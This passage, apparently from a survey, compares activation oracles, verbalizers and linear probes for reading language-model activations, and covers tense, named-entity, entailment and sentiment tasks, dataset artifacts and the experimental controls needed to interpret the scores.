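One of the seven tasks may have a lower ceiling than it appears to. The Obama headlines come from the collection of Kantamneni and colleagues, who describe the positive cases as headlines published during the Obama administration. The oracle has to say whether a headline is *about* Obama. If the labels really follow the date, the oracle will lose marks for correctly answering "No" to a 2012 headline about baseball. (The example that Karvonen and colleagues give does mention Obama, so the description may simply be loose.)

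### How a verbalizer learns without labels

Nobody has a large collection of activations paired with correct descriptions, so the developers of a verbalizer need some other way to tell a good description from a bad one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a second language model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer reads an activation $v$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to produce the original activation. Training aims to make the average squared error as small as possible:

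$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. At each step, the verbalizer samples several descriptions of the same activation. Reinforcement learning then makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to do better with the descriptions it gets. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model keeps the text readable.

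Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Scores on the five outside checks, which include classification, also rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. But the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest fraction of variance explained and still did best on four of the five checks. The comparison isn't clean because the target models also differ, but it is a reason not to rank verbalizers for different models by how well they reconstruct.

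When a judge answers a classification question from the description alone, it can only be right if the verbalizer mentions something relevant and the judge draws the right conclusion from it. The rest of the description can be inaccurate. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) reports that a similar verbalizer described a word problem about Alice giving away apples as one about Sarah giving away marbles. A judge could still tell from this that the giver is female, but would get the giver's name wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a description's claims about the theme of a text were true more often than its claims about names or quotations.

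Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, explains why this might happen. Dingeto took descriptions from a released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to something false. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test will miss some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. Reconstruction seems to reward the verbalizer for conveying the gist of a text, with little penalty for wrong details. Verbalizers should therefore do better on questions about topic or tone than on questions about names.

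### The same activations, read by a probe and a verbalizer

Chalnev ran the most direct comparison, in which a linear probe and a verbalizer read the same activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer was first trained on about 50,000 examples of questions about chatbot behaviour and of predicting nearby words, then trained by reconstruction for 4,000 steps. GPT-5 acted as the judge and received the verbalizer's description, a yes/no question, and numbers showing which parts of the description the reconstructor had relied on most.

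The "final token" columns use only the last activation of each text, and the "all tokens" columns average over every position.

| Task | Probe, final token | Verbalizer, final token | Probe, all tokens | Verbalizer, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| Gender in biographies | 81.0% | 61.3% | 96.2% | 70.8% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
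| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 63.4% |
| Language identification | 99.5% | 50.7% | 99.2% | 54.8% |
| Language identification, multilingual verbalizer | 99.5% | 78.5% | 99.2% | 85.5% |

The probe won every comparison. To see how much of its success carries over to the descriptions, subtract chance from both scores and divide:

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{\text{verbalizer accuracy} - 50\%}{\text{probe accuracy} - 50\%}$$

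With final-token activations, this gives $44.5/47.5$, or about 94%, for tense. The share is also 94% for sports news, 83% for singular and plural, 58% for sentiment, 36% for gender and about 1% for language identification.

These shares assume that each task has equal numbers of yes and no answers. The news dataset has four topics, so if only a quarter of Chalnev's test stories were about sport, always answering "no" would score 75%. The surviving share would then be $16.5/19.2$, or 86%. This wouldn't change the overall picture, but it means the shares are approximate.

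The probe's 99.5% accuracy on language identification shows that the target model registers what language it is reading, so the verbalizer's low score must have another cause. Chalnev suspected that the verbalizer had never learned to describe other languages because its training texts were all in English, and trained a second version on a corpus that included multilingual text. With the target model unchanged, accuracy rose to 78.5% and the surviving share rose from 1% to 58%. Language identification was still a held-out task, since the second version hadn't been trained to name languages, but multilingual text was no longer new to it.

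A linear probe could identify a text's language almost perfectly from one middle-layer activation of Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-4B is similar, its single-layer oracle did badly at the same task even though its input contained the information, and the extra layers probably helped by making that information easier to read. *Reading Between the Layers* suggests that the target model may work out the language in early layers, which an oracle reading only a middle layer would miss. The computation may happen there, but the probe's result suggests that the language can still be read from the middle layer.

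Averaging over all tokens raised the verbalizer's accuracy on sentiment by 7 points and on gender by 9.5, but lowered its accuracy on singular and plural subjects by 25 points. The probe's accuracy on that last task hardly changed. Conclusions about what the verbalizer can express could therefore differ considerably depending on whether the experiment averaged over tokens.

Chalnev also tested arithmetic. The target model read expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", and the verbalizer described the activation at the space after the equals sign. Each level of difficulty had 50 problems.

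| Answer length | Exact answer in description | First digit in description |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 46% | 52% |
| Two digits | 0% | 52% |
| Three digits | 0% | 24% |

The verbalizer mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem was. Three of those four numbers begin with 1, so some of the matching first digits are probably luck.

A linear probe on the target model's middle-layer activation identified the first digit of the two-digit answers 100% of the time, so the activation determined that digit and the written descriptions failed to convey it. Either the model had already partly worked out the answer by that layer, or the activation held enough about the two numbers for the probe to learn how they determine the first digit.

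A better score from the verbalizer would have been harder to interpret. If the verbalizer could recognise "4 * 7" in the activation, it could do the multiplication itself and write "28", whether or not the target model had computed the answer.

### Why the probe has an advantage

A probe for tense is trained only to classify tense, using labelled examples that generally come from the same dataset as the test. It needs to output only one number, and it can use the relevant direction in the activation whether or not people have a word for what that direction represents.

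A verbalizer selects what to mention before anyone asks a question. Chalnev's could write at most 128 tokens. The cosine similarity between its reconstructions and the original activations was about 0.8, so even after the best rescaling they missed $1 - 0.8^2$, or about 36%, of the activation's squared length. Because verbalizers are trained for reconstruction, they tend to leave out details that contribute little to it. Suppose tense accounts for 0.5% of the variation between activations. A verbalizer that never mentioned tense would lose only about 0.005 in variance explained, so training would do little to make it mention tense. A probe could still read tense almost perfectly if past-tense sentences and others were well separated along one direction.

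An oracle falls between a probe and a verbalizer. It receives the question with the activation, so it can look for the relevant information, but it has not been trained on labelled examples of a held-out task. For a training task such as tense, it has been trained on thousands, and its advantage over a verbalizer is closer to a probe's.

The probe's score is therefore a good benchmark for the other methods of reading activations, but a higher score doesn't make the probe more useful for every task. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents something unexpected can't train a probe for it, because a probe needs labeled examples and the researcher doesn't yet know what to label.

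For the comparison to be fair, the probe must also be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle to tell sycophantic responses from others and got an AUC of 0.60, against 0.77 for a probe. But they tested the probe on its training examples, and they note that this probably makes its score too high.

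### One reader for several target models

Most oracles and verbalizers are built from a copy of the model they read, so each new target model needs a new reader of the same size. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* avoids this with an adapter, a small network that converts an activation from the target model into a series of vectors that a different model can take in as if they were words. The system answers questions, so it works like an oracle despite its name.

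In training, the adapter first learns to pass on enough information for the reading model to reproduce the original text. The adapter and some weights added to the reading model are then trained together on about 950,000 questions and answers. To read another target model, one can keep the added weights fixed and train only a new adapter. With a separate adapter for each model, one 4-billion-parameter reader could read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models of up to 34 billion parameters.

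The scores can't be compared directly with the accuracies above, because they measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order. If the reference is "The review is negative", the wrong answer "The review is positive" would get 0.75 and the correct answer "Negative" would get 0.40. BERTScore compares the words by meaning, using vectors from another language model, and can fall below zero. This table gives BERTScores for methods that read Qwen3-4B's activations. LatentQA is the earlier method that supplied the questions about system prompts, and Patchscopes inserts activations into a model that hasn't been trained to read them.

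| Reader | Classification | Fact retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Universal verbalizer, trained in full for this model | 0.315 | 0.374 |
| Universal verbalizer, new adapter only | 0.323 | 0.372 |
| Activation oracle | 0.319 | 0.158 |
| LatentQA | 0.308 | 0.349 |
| Patchscopes | −0.047 | −0.340 |

The four trained readers score almost the same on classification but differ widely on facts such as a person's profession. In one experiment, the reading model kept its question-answering training but received no activation from the target model. It still did much better than an untrained model on the classification questions, but remained far behind the full system on fact retrieval. This suggests that some of the classification score comes from learning what typical answers look like, so two readers can get similar scores even if one reads activations much better than the other.

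The classification tasks were also a weaker test than those in Karvonen and colleagues' suite, because the training data here includes AG News, the news-topic dataset that they hold out.

### Training the target model to be easier to read

All these methods take the target model as it is. Dingeto instead changes the target model so that chosen information stays decodable. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one layer while the model trains. Each classifier predicts something about the text, such as whether a certain word occurred recently, and its errors count towards the model's own training loss:

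$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and $w$ sets the weight of readability relative to it. Training can lower the total by arranging the model's activations so that a linear classifier can find the chosen information.

Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using new probes that had played no part in the training. For 8 or 64 chosen words, these probes reached AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a version trained without the classifiers. With 64 words and the best settings, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.010 nats per token, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. This increase was within the margin of error of zero. Keeping 512 words readable raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token,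 which corresponds to about 13% to 18% less probability.

The new probes were essential because the attached classifiers' loss could be misleading. In one run with 512 words, the classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which is nearly always true of a rare word. A new probe could decode nothing. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed the problem.

Making the information decodable didn't make a verbalizer report it reliably. Dingeto trained new verbalizers on the altered models, and 44% to 46% of the words they listed as being in the text were there, up from 6% for the unaltered model. When a probe found the same share of the text's words, about 80% of the words it identified were correct. Neither a bigger reconstructor nor rewarding the verbalizer directly for true statements closed the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw only a small gain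 in classification and couldn't tell whether the information was missing or just hard to put into words. In Dingeto's experiment the information was certainly there, so the verbalizer was losing it.

Dingeto proposes letting the verbalizer make claims and using probes to check them. On the altered model, a probe gave a true claim a higher score than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% on the unaltered model. The check works only for information that someone chose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the altered model was no easier to read than the original. The improvement also wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay attached.

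If developers adopted this method for properties like tense and sentiment, a probe's high score on tense would confirm that the training had worked. It would no longer be evidence of what a language model encodes when it learns only to predict text.

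## Tense and named entities

Chalnev's linear probe, using one activation per sentence, distinguished past-tense sentences from others with 97.5% accuracy. It may have relied on the tense of each sentence's main verb, or just on whether any verb in the sentence ended in "-ed". Carefully chosen test sentences can separate these explanations, but the score alone can't. Tests on named entities (people, places, organisations and so on) have a similar problem. In one test, a reader may have to find and classify every name in a text, while in another it only has to confirm that the text mentioned London.

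### The tense of the main verb

Conneau and colleagues built the best-known tense task, and *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) still uses it to evaluate a new sentence encoder. A classifier gets one vector for a whole sentence and predicts whether the main clause's verb is in the present or past tense. The sentences come from books and are 5 to 28 words long. Half are in the present tense and half in the past, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

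The most important control is on vocabulary. If "played" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is never the main verb of a test sentence, so a classifier gains nothing by memorising that "played" goes with "past". The table shows how well classifiers did with different inputs.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The length of the sentence | 56.5% |
| The words, each treated as separate evidence | 77.7% |
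| The average of the words' vectors | 89.1% |
| Vectors from untrained encoders | 78.2–89.2% |
| Vectors from trained encoders | 79.7–91.5% |

The untrained encoders had random weights, but their inputs were word vectors that another model had learned from text.

These encoders were tiny by today's standards, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but it is still useful to know how little they added. The best trained encoder beat the word-vector average by only 2.4 points, even though averaging discards word order. One network scored 84.9% with random weights and 79.7% after training on entailment.

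Averages do well because the main verb of an English sentence usually has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs, as it does in 95.2% of the test sentences. A classifier that always chose the most common tense in each sentence would score about 95%, more than any of the encoders, without identifying the main verb. Even the classifier that only had the words could use this pattern. Its strongest evidence for the past tense included "lied" and "announced", and for the present "chuckles" and "frowns". These verbs helped when they appeared with an unfamiliar main verb.

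Word vectors add a second shortcut. The vectors for "played" and "jumped" have something in common that those for "play" and "jump" lack, so a classifier that has learned this pattern from some verbs can apply it to others. The vocabulary control prevents the classifier from memorising particular verbs, but not from using this pattern. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses separate sets of classifiers on 25 newer language models to identify which word an activation represents ("walk" and "walked" count as the same) and its grammatical form ("walked" and "jumped" count as the same).

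Errors in the labels also make the scores harder to interpret. The automatic parser that supplied the labels got the tense right only about 85% of the time (give or take 5 points), so a classifier that always gave the true tense would have scored about the same. The higher scores suggest that some classifiers had learned to copy the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues suspect this of their top-scoring encoder, which had learned to reproduce the same parser's output.

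Current models leave almost no room for improvement on simple sentences. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, trained linear probes to distinguish past, present and future in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of the reader's positive answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the true cases that it finds):

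$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best probe for each model reached an F1 of 1.0 on a test set of 281 sentences. (If every answer was right, the true error rate could still be about 1%.)

But the probes already scored above 0.90 on the embedding layer, which holds each token's vector before the model has mixed in any context. The probes read the sum of these vectors over the sentence, so at that layer their input showed which tokens the sentence contained but not their order. Klerings and colleagues had also kept only training sentences with a single verb. The probes' perfect score shows that tense is very easy to decode from these models, but the training data never required them to tell the main verb from other verbs.

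### When the verbs disagree

In *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, Bacon and Regier (2018) argue that the high scores Conneau and colleagues reported are weak evidence that an encoder represents grammatical structure. Their example of a harder sentence is "we know who won", which has a present-tense main verb and a past-tense subordinate verb. They collected between 12,000 and 31,000 sentences in each of English, Spanish, French and Italian, and counted how many words in each sentence had a tense that conflicted with the main verb's.

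They then trained classifiers on the sum of each sentence's word vectors. In all four languages, the error rate tended to rise with the number of conflicting words, but sentence length made no difference. This was work in progress, and Bacon and Regier had no results yet for the recurrent networks they planned to test. Their results show that conflicting verbs make a method that ignores word order less accurate, but not how well a language model handles them.

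A pair of sentences makes the difficulty precise:

- The guard who smiled waits by the door.
- The guard who waits smiled by the door.

The main verb is in the present tense in the first sentence and the past tense in the second. Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so their word vectors have the same average. A classifier that uses only this average will give both sentences the same answer and get exactly one right. A classifier that consistently gets both right over many such pairs must be using information about word order.

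Even this doesn't prove that the reader has identified the main verb, because the main verb comes last in both sentences and a reader could report the tense of the most recent verb. Adding "we know who won" rules this out.

| Sentence | Main verb | First verb | Last verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| They played soccer yesterday | Past | Past | Past |
| The guard who smiled waits by the door | Present | Past | Present |
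| The guard who waits smiled by the door | Past | Present | Past |
| We know who won | Present | Present | Past |

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on a tense task, and their example pairs the sentence "They played soccer yesterday" with the question "Is this statement in the present tense?" Every shortcut in the table gives the right answer, and so does the word "yesterday". A correct "No" shows that the activation carried some sign of the past. A reader would need to know something about how the clauses fit together to get all three of the other sentences right.

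Time words need their own controls. A reader that relies on "yesterday" will wrongly label "Yesterday's winners play again" as past tense. Klerings and colleagues mention "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", where the verb is in the present tense but the event is in the future. An oracle that answers "No" when asked if this sentence is in the present tense may have interpreted the sentence correctly but taken "tense" to mean the time of the event. The experimenter has to decide whether the labels follow the verb's tense or the time of the event, and phrase the question accordingly.

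### Finding a name and giving its type

*Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) divides named entity recognition into two parts. Mention detection finds the span of text that refers to an entity, and entity typing assigns that span a category such as person, organisation or event. In "the New York Film Festival opened", a system has to mark all four words of the name and label them as an event, and it gets no credit for marking "New York" as a place.

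One study attempted full named entity recognition using only the internal states of a language model. One classifier predicts an entity type from each token's activation. A second finds the spans of text that form entities, using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. With GPT-2 XL, classifying each token separately gave an F1 of 71% on the validation data of one news dataset, and adding the span classifier raised this to about 90%. On the test data, the combined method scored 85%, compared with about 95% for a specialised system. Its performance was limited mainly by how well it found the spans.

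What counts as a mention also varies between datasets. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small probe on an early layer of Llama 3.2-1B to find entity mentions, ignoring their types. Across 13 datasets it found 93% of the labelled mentions, but only 23% of the spans it marked were labelled in the datasets. Most of the rest seem to be reasonable mentions that the annotation rules excluded, since a language model acting as judge accepted more than 90% of the probe's spans. On one dataset, which counts pronouns as mentions and includes the "the" in "the president", the probe found only 42% of the labelled mentions. A low score on the full task can therefore reflect a difference in definitions.

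*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) avoids the problem by supplying the span. In its method, *edge probing*, the classifier receives only the vectors for the tokens inside the span and predicts a label. For the span "Disney" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the correct label is "organisation". The classifier doesn't receive the vectors for "global brand", so it can use those words only if the model has already put information about them into the vector for "Disney".

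Tenney and colleagues compared each model's vectors with a baseline that used only word-level vectors, computed without any context.

| Model | F1 from the words alone | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| ELMo | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| GPT | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| BERT-base | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 96.5 |

An entity's type can usually be guessed from its name. "Disney" is nearly always an organisation, so a classifier can do well by learning which names belong to which category. Context added between 1.9 and 5.3 points, much less than it added for grammatical tasks. For ELMo, it added 3.5 points on entities but 16 on semantic roles, which include who did what to whom. The baseline scores on entities were already high, though, so ELMo's 3.5-point gain removed 44% of the remaining errors. Its vectors therefore carry some information about type beyond the name itself.

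GPT is the only model in the table that reads strictly from left to right, as current large language models do. Its vector for "Disney" can't reflect "global brand", because those words come later. This puts a hard limit on what a reader can get from the activation at a name. "Washington" is a person in "Washington crossed the river at night" and a place in "Washington floods every spring", but its activation is identical in both because the model has read the same text up to that point. A reader will therefore give the same type for both and be wrong about at least one. Popovič and Färber give a similar example, "Harry Potter is a book title", where it is reasonable for a model to represent a person after reading only the first two words.

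### Confirming that a text mentioned London

The named entity task in Karvonen and colleagues' suite requires much less. In their example, the target model reads "Thousands of protesters have marched through London", and the oracle has to answer "Does this text mention London?" The question supplies the name, and the oracle doesn't have to find where it appears in the text or know that London is a city. The task would be much the same if the question were about "protesters".

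Its closest predecessor is therefore the word content task of Conneau and colleagues rather than edge probing. They chose 1,000 words of medium frequency and collected sentences that each contained exactly one of them. The classifier had to identify the word from the sentence's vector. They call this a surface task because anyone who can see the tokens can solve it without knowing the language. Classifiers identified the right word 91.6% of the time from the average of the word vectors, and between 8.7% and 87.3% of the time from the vectors of trained encoders.

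The oracle's task can be easier still, because it only has to accept or reject one name. If the randomly chosen wrong name is "Baghdad", an oracle that has only a vague idea that the text is about Britain can answer correctly. Questions about Manchester or Birmingham would better test whether it had recovered the name. To test whether it had recovered the type as well, an experimenter could use "Jack London wrote about the Yukon" and ask whether the text mentions the city of London.

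These versions of the two tasks support quite different conclusions.

| Task | What a high score supports |
|---|---|
| "Does this text mention London?" with random wrong names | The reader recovered the word, or enough of the topic to reject an unrelated name |
| The same question with similar wrong names | The reader recovered the word |
| Edge probing of entities | The reader recovered a category, though often one that the name alone would reveal |
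| Full named entity recognition | The reader recovered both the boundaries of names and their categories |
| Main-verb tense in ordinary sentences | The reader recovered a grammatical category, from any of several cues |
| Main-verb tense with conflicting verbs | The reader recovered something about the sentence's grammatical structure |

### What the final token has to carry

Edge probing reads the activations at the name itself. Morand and colleagues and Popovič and Färber also expect these activations to hold the most information about the name, particularly at its last token. But an oracle that gets a single activation from near the end of a text can recover an earlier name or verb only if the target model has passed that information forward. Attention makes this possible, but each activation need not contain everything the model has read, because the model learns to keep what helps it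 predict the text that follows.

Passing tense information on to later tokens is plausibly useful, since a story that began in the past will probably continue in it. Klerings and colleagues found that the final token's activation was only slightly less informative than the sum of all tokens' activations, although it worked well only in the earlier middle layers. In "The guard who smiled waits by the door", the activation at "door" would have to carry the tense of "waits", three words back, and keep it separate from the tense of "smiled".

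A particular name may be harder to recover than tense from the end of a text. In the 2018 experiments, classifiers reading one encoder's vectors scored 90.9% on tense but 10.3% on word content, or 0.82 and 0.10 on the chance-adjusted scale. Conneau and colleagues add that a word may still be present in a form their classifier couldn't read. Each vector also represented a whole sentence and came from a much older network, so the gap may be smaller in a current language model. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) repeats the word content task on newer models, with linear probes that read only the last token. *The Ignition Index* (2026) runs the equivalent test for categories, using a probe to predict the main type of named entity in a sentence from the final token's activation.

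A name at the very end of a text can also be a problem, because the activation may come from a word before it. The example about the protesters, as Karvonen and colleagues print it, ends with "London", but their training activations come from slightly before the end of a text. An activation from "marched" would precede the name, so an oracle could at best guess it from the context. In the soccer sentence, "played" comes early, so an activation from "soccer" can still reflect it.

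When an oracle fails to report a name from the final activation, an experimenter can train one probe to detect the name at the name's last token and another at the end of the text. If both succeed, the information reached the end but the oracle failed to report it. If only the probe at the name succeeds, the target model may not have carried the name forward, and giving the oracle an activation from closer to the name would probably help.

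## Entailment and sentiment

Entailment, unlike tense or names, is a relation between two texts. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In the entailment task that Karvonen and colleagues used to train their oracle, the target model reads only the first sentence, and the second appears in the question to the oracle. An oracle could answer correctly by reading the activation and reasoning about both sentences, but it might also get the answer from some feature of the question alone.

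### How people wrote the entailment pairs

In *natural language inference*, a system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the pair is "neutral". The oracle's questions come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three more captions: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

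In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence has a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other has a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. Because SNLI's sentences were captions for photographs, its workers could assume that both described the same scene. An oracle's question doesn't mention a photograph, so the oracle has to learn this convention from its training examples.

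For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people each gave a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and individual labels matched the majority 89.0% of the time. Each of those labels also counted towards the majority, so a person whose label did not count would score a little under 89%. An oracle that scored much higher would probably have learned the workers' habits as well as the meaning of the sentences.

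### Answering from the hypothesis alone

Those habits let a classifier predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without showing it any premises. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the same kind of classifier scored 52% to 54%, against about 35% for the most common label. The problem therefore isn't limited to photo captions, since MultiNLI takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English (*Lost in Inference*, 2024).

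The workers had to write many sentences quickly, and they seem to have found formulas. To write a caption that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or left out a number. To write one that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer. Their false captions often contained "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. Mentioning a cat also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since "animals" and "outdoors" both appear in the suggested true caption and became signs of entailment.

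Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into the pairs their classifier got right and the pairs it got wrong. The best of three ordinary models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. It clearly learned something beyond the clues, but much less than a reader would infer from its overall score of 86.5%. Deleting the easy pairs wouldn't solve the problem. For example, removing every contradiction that contained "no" would make the word a sign that a pair was not a contradiction.

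These clues still affect recent work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained a model on SNLI's hypotheses alone and found that it was most confident about contradictions, where its strongest clues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The paper trained its main model with less weight on examples containing such clues, which raised its SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points. The test pairs contain the same clues, so the small effect is unsurprising, and ordinary SNLI accuracy is a poor way to find out whether a model relies on them.

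The label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone even when language models write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found this with classifiers trained on three sets of such hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, so the models' hypotheses may share some patterns.

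A dataset can also be too hard to be useful. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples over several rounds, trying to fool a model. On the second round's test set, a model that read both sentences scored 43.3%, and one that read only the hypothesis scored 42.6%. A dataset is useful for testing activation readers when the gap between these two scores is large. Current models are much more capable and might show a large gap on the same pairs, which would make the pairs a better source of questions than SNLI.

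### Matching words between the two sentences

A reader with some information about the premise can take another shortcut by checking whether the two sentences share words. This often works. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to catch models that rely on this shortcut. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The table shows results for BERT, a language model they trained on MultiNLI.

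| Shortcut | A pair for which it fails | BERT when the hypothesis follows | BERT when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premise contains all the words | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| The premise contains the words as an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| The words are a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

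BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so BERT did far worse than chance whenever the shortcut failed. Online workers, by contrast, did about equally well on both kinds of pair, averaging 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Another researcher had found that it was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it misclassified every pair in which the subject and object changed places, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, BERT's scores rose to almost 100%, though the improvement transferred only partly to kinds of sentence left out of the extra examples. Training on MultiNLI alone had provided little pressure to use grammatical information,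 since 2,158 of its training pairs fit the word-matching shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

BERT's scores are weak evidence about current language models, but an oracle trained on SNLI could easily have learned the same shortcut. It might recover only the words "doctor", "paid" and "actor" from an activation, find them all in the question and answer "Yes". HANS pairs would expose this if the experimenter changed the question to ask whether the second sentence must be true if the first is. The oracle's current question asks only whether the two are *consistent*, and a doctor who was paid by an actor may well have paid the actor too.

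### The premise in the activation, the hypothesis in the question

In Karvonen and colleagues' example, the target model reads "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country." The oracle receives an activation from that sentence, along with the question "Is the next sentence logically consistent with what came before?" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." The correct answer is no.

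This pair is also one of the examples in the paper that introduced SNLI, where all five annotators called it a contradiction. But "sleeping" is one of the words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradictions. The oracle could have learned this from the SNLI pairs in its training data, and it could then give the right answer even if the activation it received were random noise.

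An oracle that used only the clues might be right roughly 75% of the time. The hypothesis-only classifier's 67.0% accuracy on three labels is a chance-adjusted score of about 0.5, which is equivalent to 75% accuracy on a yes/no task. The true figure could be higher or lower, partly because it depends on how the neutral pairs are handled. Balancing the yes and no answers doesn't remove the clues, since they are in the hypotheses themselves.

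Even an oracle that ignored the clues would not be reporting the target model's view of the pair. The target model never reads "The man is sleeping", so its activation can't contain a judgement about whether the two sentences agree. The oracle has to recover something about the premise, such as the fact that the man is inspecting a uniform, and then do the reasoning itself. A good score shows that the activation carries some of the premise's content and that the oracle can reason with it. That is quite different from tense, which the target model may already have worked out. (Reasoning from a recovered premise is a form of text inversion.)

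To test the target model's own judgement, an experimenter could give it both sentences and take an activation from after the second. The experimenter would then ask the oracle whether the second sentence follows from the first, without including either sentence in the question. The activation might encode the clue words, so the experiment would still need a hypothesis-only baseline.

The obvious experiment for the existing version is to ask the same questions with an activation from the right premise, with one from another pair's premise, and with no activation. The table gives invented scores for two extreme oracles, assuming equal numbers of entailed and contradicted hypotheses.

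| What the oracle receives with the question | An oracle that uses only clues in the hypothesis | An oracle that uses only the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the right premise | 75% | 90% |
| Activation from another pair's premise | 75% | About 50% |
| No activation | 75% | 50% |

The second oracle nearly always answers "No" when given the wrong premise, because a random caption rarely supports the hypothesis. That answer is correct only for the contradictions. A real oracle will probably fall between these extremes. If it scored 85% with the right activation and 75% without one, the activation would have removed 40% of the errors the oracle makes from the question alone. If shuffling the activations did not change the entailment score, the score would not be evidence of how well the oracle reads them.

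A weakness of the condition with no activation is that the oracle always received an activation in training, so a low score might only mean that the prompt was unfamiliar. A fairer baseline would be a second oracle trained on the same questions with shuffled activations throughout, so that it learns whatever it can from the questions alone. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* suggests that it could learn a lot, because its reading model did surprisingly well on classification with no activation.

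Better still, the experimenter could use each hypothesis twice. "The man is sleeping" would be paired once with the premise about the man inspecting a uniform and once with a premise about a man napping on a train. An oracle that relied only on the question would give the same answer both times and score exactly 50%. SNLI's workers wrote several hypotheses for each premise, so somebody would have to write the extra premises.

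Verbalizers need a similar check. If the question given to the judge includes the hypothesis, as it may in Lek and colleagues' entailment task, the judge can also use the clues in the hypothesis. Giving the judge a description of the wrong premise would show how much those clues contribute.

### Sentiment labels and the sentiment unit

Sentiment questions avoid much of this problem, because the target model reads the whole review and the question "Is this a negative review?" reveals very little about the answer. But the review itself contains shortcuts. People who like a film tend to use pleasant words, so a reader can do well by detecting such words.

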